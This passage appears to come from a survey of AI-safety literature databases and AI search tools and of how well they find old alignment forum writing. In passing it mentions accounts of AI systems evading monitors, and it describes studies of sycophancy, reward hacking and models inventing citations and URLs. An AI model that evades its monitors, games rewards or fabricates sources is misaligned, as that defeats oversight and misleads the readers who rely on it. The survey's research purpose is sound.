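The database has almost no forum posts. Claude's original search found a couple, and the compiler agreed that this was not enough but had found no systematic way to add more. Following citations also missed some research that its authors had published on their own websites. Commenters noted that the database had nothing from Distill, an online journal known for its interactive articles. The compiler found that two papers from Anthropic's interpretability site were also missing. A former member of Anthropic's interpretability team said the arXiv versions had almost no citations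 and the web pages contained many extra results.

The post describes no systematic check of Claude's summaries, but it does caution readers not to rely much on the scores Claude gave each paper for novelty and practical use. The compiler found the database very helpful for choosing datasets for another project, which is encouraging but only one person's experience. Errors could matter a lot if an AI reads only the summaries. If, say, 2% of them left out the paper's main idea, about 80 of the 4,000 papers would be nearly impossible to find by that idea. Checking 200 summaries against their papers would give a rough error rate in a few days.

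*The Guardrail* describes a website that automatically collects new papers from arXiv every day and uses a language model to pick out the relevant ones. It also covers the 2025 papers from two machine-learning conferences, and once a week it ranks ten papers by significance and novelty. Its creator says that the model misses some papers but greatly reduces the work of scanning abstracts. The announcement doesn't mention forum posts among the site's sources, so the site is more useful for keeping up with new papers than for finding old theory.

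| Project | Forum posts | Comments | Wikis and blogs | How works get in | Last known update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* | 161 | No | Some | Two people choose them | December 2020 |
| *AI Safety Papers* | Same as above | No | Same as above | Copied from the database above | December 2020 |
| *AI Alignment Research Dataset* | Alignment Forum, plus selected LessWrong and EA Forum posts | Only the number | Arbital and 17 blogs and websites | Programs download chosen sources; volunteers add others | November 2023 (public copy) |
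| Claude-built database | Very few | No | Very few | Citations, then Claude's judgment | 2026 |
| *The Guardrail* | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | A language model filters new papers | Daily, by design |

### Has upkeep been the main obstacle?

For recent research, the dates suggest that it has. The first three projects in the table each put a usable collection online and then stopped updating it, or at least the public copy. All three depended on volunteers or people with other jobs. Readers of the announcements for the bibliography, the search site and the AISafety.info chatbot eventually asked whether anyone was still working on them.

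The reluctance is easy to understand. A full-time safety researcher who kept a similar database agreed on the EA Forum that an exhaustive one would be valuable. They planned to keep adding links but expected to fall behind on the summaries, because they thought research was a better use of their time. New papers have also been appearing faster, and a copy from November 2023 lacks the thousands that have come out since.

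For early theory, gaps in the original collection are a bigger problem than a lack of updates, because a 2023 copy of a 2009 post is usually as good as a new one. StampyAI names no mailing lists among its sources, so Dai's 1999 message about UDASSA would be in the dataset only if somebody had added it by hand. Riedel and Deibel didn't attempt complete coverage of work from before 2016, partly because organizations often lacked full records that far back.

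Comments on LessWrong are easier to get because the May 2026 copy of the site includes them. Anyone building an alignment collection could start there, but would have to separate arguments about alignment from everything else and store each comment with enough of its thread to make sense. None of the projects in the table has done this yet.

Old documents need some upkeep, because links break and terminology changes. A regular schedule might help. AISafety.com, which lists courses, funders and local groups, used to correct entries mostly as its team heard of changes. *Bryce Robertson's Quick takes* describes a new schedule for checking each list in full, with urgent corrections in between. A literature collection could do the same, perhaps with a language model making the first pass and a person checking doubtful cases.

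The code for these projects may outlast the data. The compiler of the Claude-built database has started using StampyAI's software to add LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and blogs. The person working on that software said it still couldn't collect comments, and someone replied that they were "working on this right now".

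## Can AI search tools find these ideas now?

AI tools can now find an old post from a plain description of its argument, so readers no longer have to guess its exact words. But in recent tests on academic papers, even the best tools missed about half to four-fifths of what they were supposed to find. Nobody seems to have published a similar test on alignment forum posts.

### Recall and retrieval

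A language model can recall an old post's idea from its training text, or it can search for pages when someone asks a question and read the results.

Models recall ideas best when many people have written about them. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites Niimi's finding that models reproduce a reference more accurately the more citations it has, with accuracy rising by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in citations. A model's training text probably includes hundreds of discussions of updateless decision theory. It will include far fewer of Wei Dai's 2010 repair, and a good objection in an old comment thread may appear only once, if at all.

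A model that has memorized too little may invent a plausible reference. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) describes a benchmark of 13 models across 40 research fields, where the rate of invented references ranged from 14% to 95%. When a reference is real, its title tends to be the most accurate part and its DOI the least accurate. Someone checking a model's recall of a forum post should therefore search for the title rather than rely on the URL.

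Some alignment researchers would rather not train models on certain posts, such as detailed accounts of how an AI could evade its monitors. A model trained without those posts could still find them by searching.

A model can also use what it remembers to search better. If a reader asks about "misgeneralization", a model that remembers the older terms "context disaster" and "treacherous turn" can search for all three.

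### How search by meaning works

*Semantic search* compares what texts are about instead of which words they contain. *I built a semantic search engine for LessWrong* describes a system that first splits each document into passages of about 360 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or very roughly 270 words. An embedding model, like the one Kirchner and colleagues used, then turns each passage into a vector, here a list of 1,024 numbers.

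Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, even if they share few words. To compare two vectors *a* and *b*, the software calculates the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. The site returns the 100 documents closest to the one the reader started from. In chatbots such as AISafety.info's, a language model then reads the best matches before it answers.

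Suppose a reader searches for "an AI behaves well while it is weak and does terrible things once it is powerful". Arbital's article on context disasters describes that situation at length, so its vector should be close to the query's, even though the query doesn't contain the article's title. This avoids vocabulary mismatch without a volunteer having to add the newer name to the old page.

Long posts are harder to match. The LessWrong engine averages a document's passages into a single vector, which can hide an argument that takes up only one of them. If a post has ten passages of equal weight, with one matching the query exactly and nine on a single unrelated subject, the matching passage scores 1 but the average scores only 1/√82, or about 0.11. A tool that compares the query with each passage separately would find the argument easily, but it would have to store ten vectors instead of one.

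Most comments fit in a single passage, so averaging is less of a problem for them, but they lack context. If a reply never names the theory it is about, its vector may not be close to that of a question about the theory. Storing each comment with the post's title and the comment it answers would probably help.

A search tool can only return pages it has, however good its ranking method, so one limited to LessWrong will miss anything from the old mailing lists. Website owners can also ask AI crawlers to stay away, as many news sites do.

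An AI search tool can find the right idea and still credit the wrong person. If a later post explains an idea more clearly than the original, it may rank first, and a model could then name its author as the source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports the results of CiteME, a 2024 test in which models had to read an excerpt from a paper and identify the work it cited. Language models alone got 4–18% right and models with search tools got 35%, compared with 70% for human experts. Models have improved a lot since 2024, but it is still worth checking the dates to see who had an idea first.

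### How much do the tools find?

In *LINEAGE*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested 19 search methods on papers from 17 AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. They linked two papers if one had used the other's method as a baseline in its experiments. These links form chains, since the baseline paper has baselines of its own. The researchers then described 10,000 papers in eight ways each and checked how many of the linked papers each search method put in its top 20 results.

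| Kind of search | Best example | Linked papers found |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words, in a fixed collection of 121,048 papers | BM25 | 22.1% |
| Matching meaning, in the same collection | Qwen3-Embedding (4B) | 30.6% |
| An AI agent searching the same collection repeatedly | Tongyi-DeepResearch | 31.9% |
| Online search engine | Google Search | 9.6% |
| Language model with online search | GPT-5.4 | 7.2% |

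(The last three rows come from a smaller sample of queries, so the tiny gap between the agent and the embedding model may not mean anything.)

The best embedding models found clearly more than word matching did, but two other embedding models found less. The test may slightly favor search by meaning, because Wu and colleagues rewrote any query that an embedding model couldn't use to find the original paper.

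The wording of the query made a big difference. The embedding models found 40% of the linked papers on average when given a paper's title and abstract, 18% when given a short description of how the method worked, and 7% when given only a few keywords about the method. Readers who remember how an argument goes but not what it was called are therefore likely to have trouble finding it.

The methods also did worse further along the chain, finding an average of 28% of papers one link away and 7% of those three links away. An old forum idea may have passed through several posts before it reached a paper, and tracing it back could be just as hard.

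These scores probably understate how useful the tools are. A search could return 20 highly relevant papers and score zero because nobody had compared them in an experiment.

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) includes a task closer to finding old ideas. Seven "deep research" agents, which search and browse for some time before writing a report, tried five times each to find up to 20 papers from before 2005 on how calcium binds to a heart protein. The target was the 19 papers behind a table in a 2006 review.

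Claude Opus 4.8 did best, averaging 54%, but its runs ranged from 37% to 74% with identical instructions. GPT-5.5 was second with 39%. Anyone using such a tool to check whether an idea is new should run it more than once, and preferably try a second model.

Finding the papers was the weak step. When Romanov and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the articles and a detailed prompt written by an expert, it extracted about 96% of the required details correctly. When it had to find the articles itself, using a prompt written by a model, it extracted only 37% correctly. The models also had some trouble with articles from the 1980s, which used different terms from later ones. Early alignment writing also uses different terms from later work, though the terms changed over a shorter period.

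A third test, *TaxoBench* (2026), checked whether seven deep research agents could find the papers that experts had cited on a topic. The best agent found 21% of them. Three newer agents found at most 25%, mostly by listing more papers, including more irrelevant ones.

Expert reference lists are an imperfect standard, however. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), a language model judged 51% of the papers that human authors had cited to be at least moderately relevant, compared with 86–88% of those chosen by the best automated rankers. The human authors also cited their direct collaborators 2.5 times as often as those rankers did. Because the judge is a language model, it may favor the same papers as the rankers, but some of the "missed" papers in such tests surely mattered little.

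The same paper found that an AI pipeline could retrieve roughly ten times as much relevant work as a simple keyword search of an academic index. The pipeline read the full starting paper, then followed its references and their references. Following references is little help in finding a forum post unless papers cite the post and the index records the citation, and the index often doesn't.

### Invented citations, and where the tools look

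Models sometimes invent sources even when they have real search results to work from. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, 3–13% of the web addresses such models gave were made up. At that rate, a list of 20 links would contain about one to three false ones on average.

How often agents invent references depends heavily on the model. In the heart-protein test, five of the seven agents invented none. Qwen3.7-Plus invented 27 of its 60 different references and made mistakes in another 31, leaving two that were fully correct. GLM-5.2 invented 20 of 69. Invented references are easy to catch because the link fails or a search for the title finds nothing, but it takes longer to notice that a real post doesn't contain the argument a model attributes to it.

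Whether a tool can return a forum post depends on where it searches. General deep research agents usually search the open web, where LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are easy to reach. Tools built on an academic index miss whatever that index leaves out. The online tools in the conference-paper test could have searched more widely, but Wu and colleagues restricted them to academic sources.

None of these tests therefore shows how often an AI tool would find Dai's repair or Christiano's early posts. Forum posts might be easier to find than papers because their full text is free, whereas 37% of the real papers that the heart-protein agents cited were behind a paywall or otherwise closed. But forum posts might also be harder to find because they have fewer formal citations and no abstracts. Researchers could test this cheaply by describing 100 old forum arguments without naming them, including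 some made only in comments, and counting how many each tool traces to the original.

### An experiment with automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers indirect evidence that gathering earlier work helps AI systems. In the study, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in small language models, including sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth.

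Four "librarian" agents first searched the open web and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods. Each entry explained a method's main idea, when it was likely to help and how to reproduce it. Five other agents then proposed training methods, tested them and posted the results on a shared forum. Their score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect one that they closed. For example, if training raises a model from 60% to 72% on a test, the method has closed 30% of the gap. The overall score combined several such tests.

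The researchers repeated the sycophancy experiment with one part of the system removed at a time to see which parts mattered. Removing the literature review lowered the result from 29.4% to 20.7%, and removing the shared forum lowered it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing internet access had no detectable effect.

Chen and colleagues call this suggestive because they ran each condition only once. Another reason for caution is that the complete system's result differs between the two comparisons, at 29.4% in one and 23.3% in the other. If both figures come from full runs, chance alone can shift the result by about six points, which is most of the apparent benefit of the review.

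If the effect is real, it favors organized summaries over live searching. The agents may have gained little from the internet because they already knew the main papers from training. They also stuck closely to well-known work. About 98% of their methods for sycophancy were variations on one approach, which built on a 2023 paper. Agents like these might never find an obscure post unless somebody put it in the survey.

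The researchers took several of their tests for "reward hacking" from a 2024 Alignment Forum post, though their experiment wasn't about forum writing. Reward hacking is when a model exploits a flawed measure of success.

### Tools for searching LessWrong

Several people have built tools that search LessWrong by meaning.

| Tool | What it covers | What the reader enters | Are comments included? |
|---|---|---|---|
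| *I built a semantic search engine for LessWrong* | LessWrong and 173 Substack publications | The address of a post | Those with at least 5 karma |
| *Semantic search over every LessWrong post* | LessWrong | Any text, including a draft | No |
| Scry | LessWrong, arXiv, Hacker News, tweets and more | A request to an AI agent | Yes |

The second tool is the simplest for an author checking whether an idea is new. Its builder tested it by pasting in the text of its own announcement, and the top result was the announcement of the first tool. The second tool adds new posts every few hours, and a dollar would pay for nearly four million searches. The builder of the first tool thinks search by meaning should become a core feature of LessWrong.

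Scry is the most flexible search tool. According to *Show LW*, the post that announced it, an AI agent can combine search by meaning with SQL, a standard language for querying databases. A reader could ask for comments from before 2013 that resemble a particular objection, sorted by date. The agent has to turn that request into a correct query, and a newcomer may not be able to check whether the query is right.

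Aaron Bergman built another search site, for writing by effective altruists and rationalists. Readers can rank its EA Forum results by a mix of karma and similarity, but he couldn't offer this for LessWrong because of its limits on automated requests. The EA Forum has a separate site for bots, with looser limits.

LessWrong now publishes instructions for AI agents, with plain-text addresses for searching the site and for reading posts, tag pages, sequences and comments. An agent can fetch a single comment or a whole thread with the oldest comments first. The instructions include examples for curl, one of the two download programs that the site blocked in 2023. People who use Claude in a browser may first have to add LessWrong to a list of permitted sites.

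Authors can also give an agent access to an unpublished draft. By default, LessWrong instructs the agent to look for earlier arguments or research that it would be "a major oversight" not to mention. This could prevent some accidental repetition, because the author learns about the earlier work before publishing. There are no figures yet on how often it works.

### AI-written posts make searching harder

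Language models have also made it much easier to produce text that people then have to search through. LessWrong's moderators have been rejecting several AI-written posts a day from new users.

Under LessWrong's current policy, text that an AI wrote or substantially edited must go in a labeled block. The site automatically rejects posts that score too high on its AI detector, and this now applies to established users too. Authors can still use AI tools to look for earlier work, because they don't need to label facts or arguments found with an AI's help as long as they write the text themselves. LessWrong's previous policy let an AI agent submit a post without a human collaborator, but only if the agent had little-known information that was likely to substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future.

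The labels mark where each AI-written block begins and ends in the plain-text version of a page, so a search tool could leave those blocks out or rank them lower. But some AI-assisted writing will have no label. Neel Nanda, who dictates drafts and has an AI tidy them up, worried that the policy would cover several of his popular posts. The site's staff replied that those posts were fine and that the detector hadn't flagged them.

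Search by meaning is particularly vulnerable to repetition. Suppose 30 AI-written posts restate an argument from 2010. Their vectors will all be close to the original's, so a page of 20 results might not include the original. An exact search for the original author's unusual term would be less affected, because the newer posts are likely to use current vocabulary.

Readers who follow citations instead can run into invented references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites an analysis of 100 fabricated references in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Two-thirds of them were entirely invented, so a reader tracing an idea through them would find no such source.

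Nearly all early alignment theory predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so a reader can exclude most AI-written text by limiting a search to earlier dates. This works only if the tool has a date filter and imported pages have kept their original dates.
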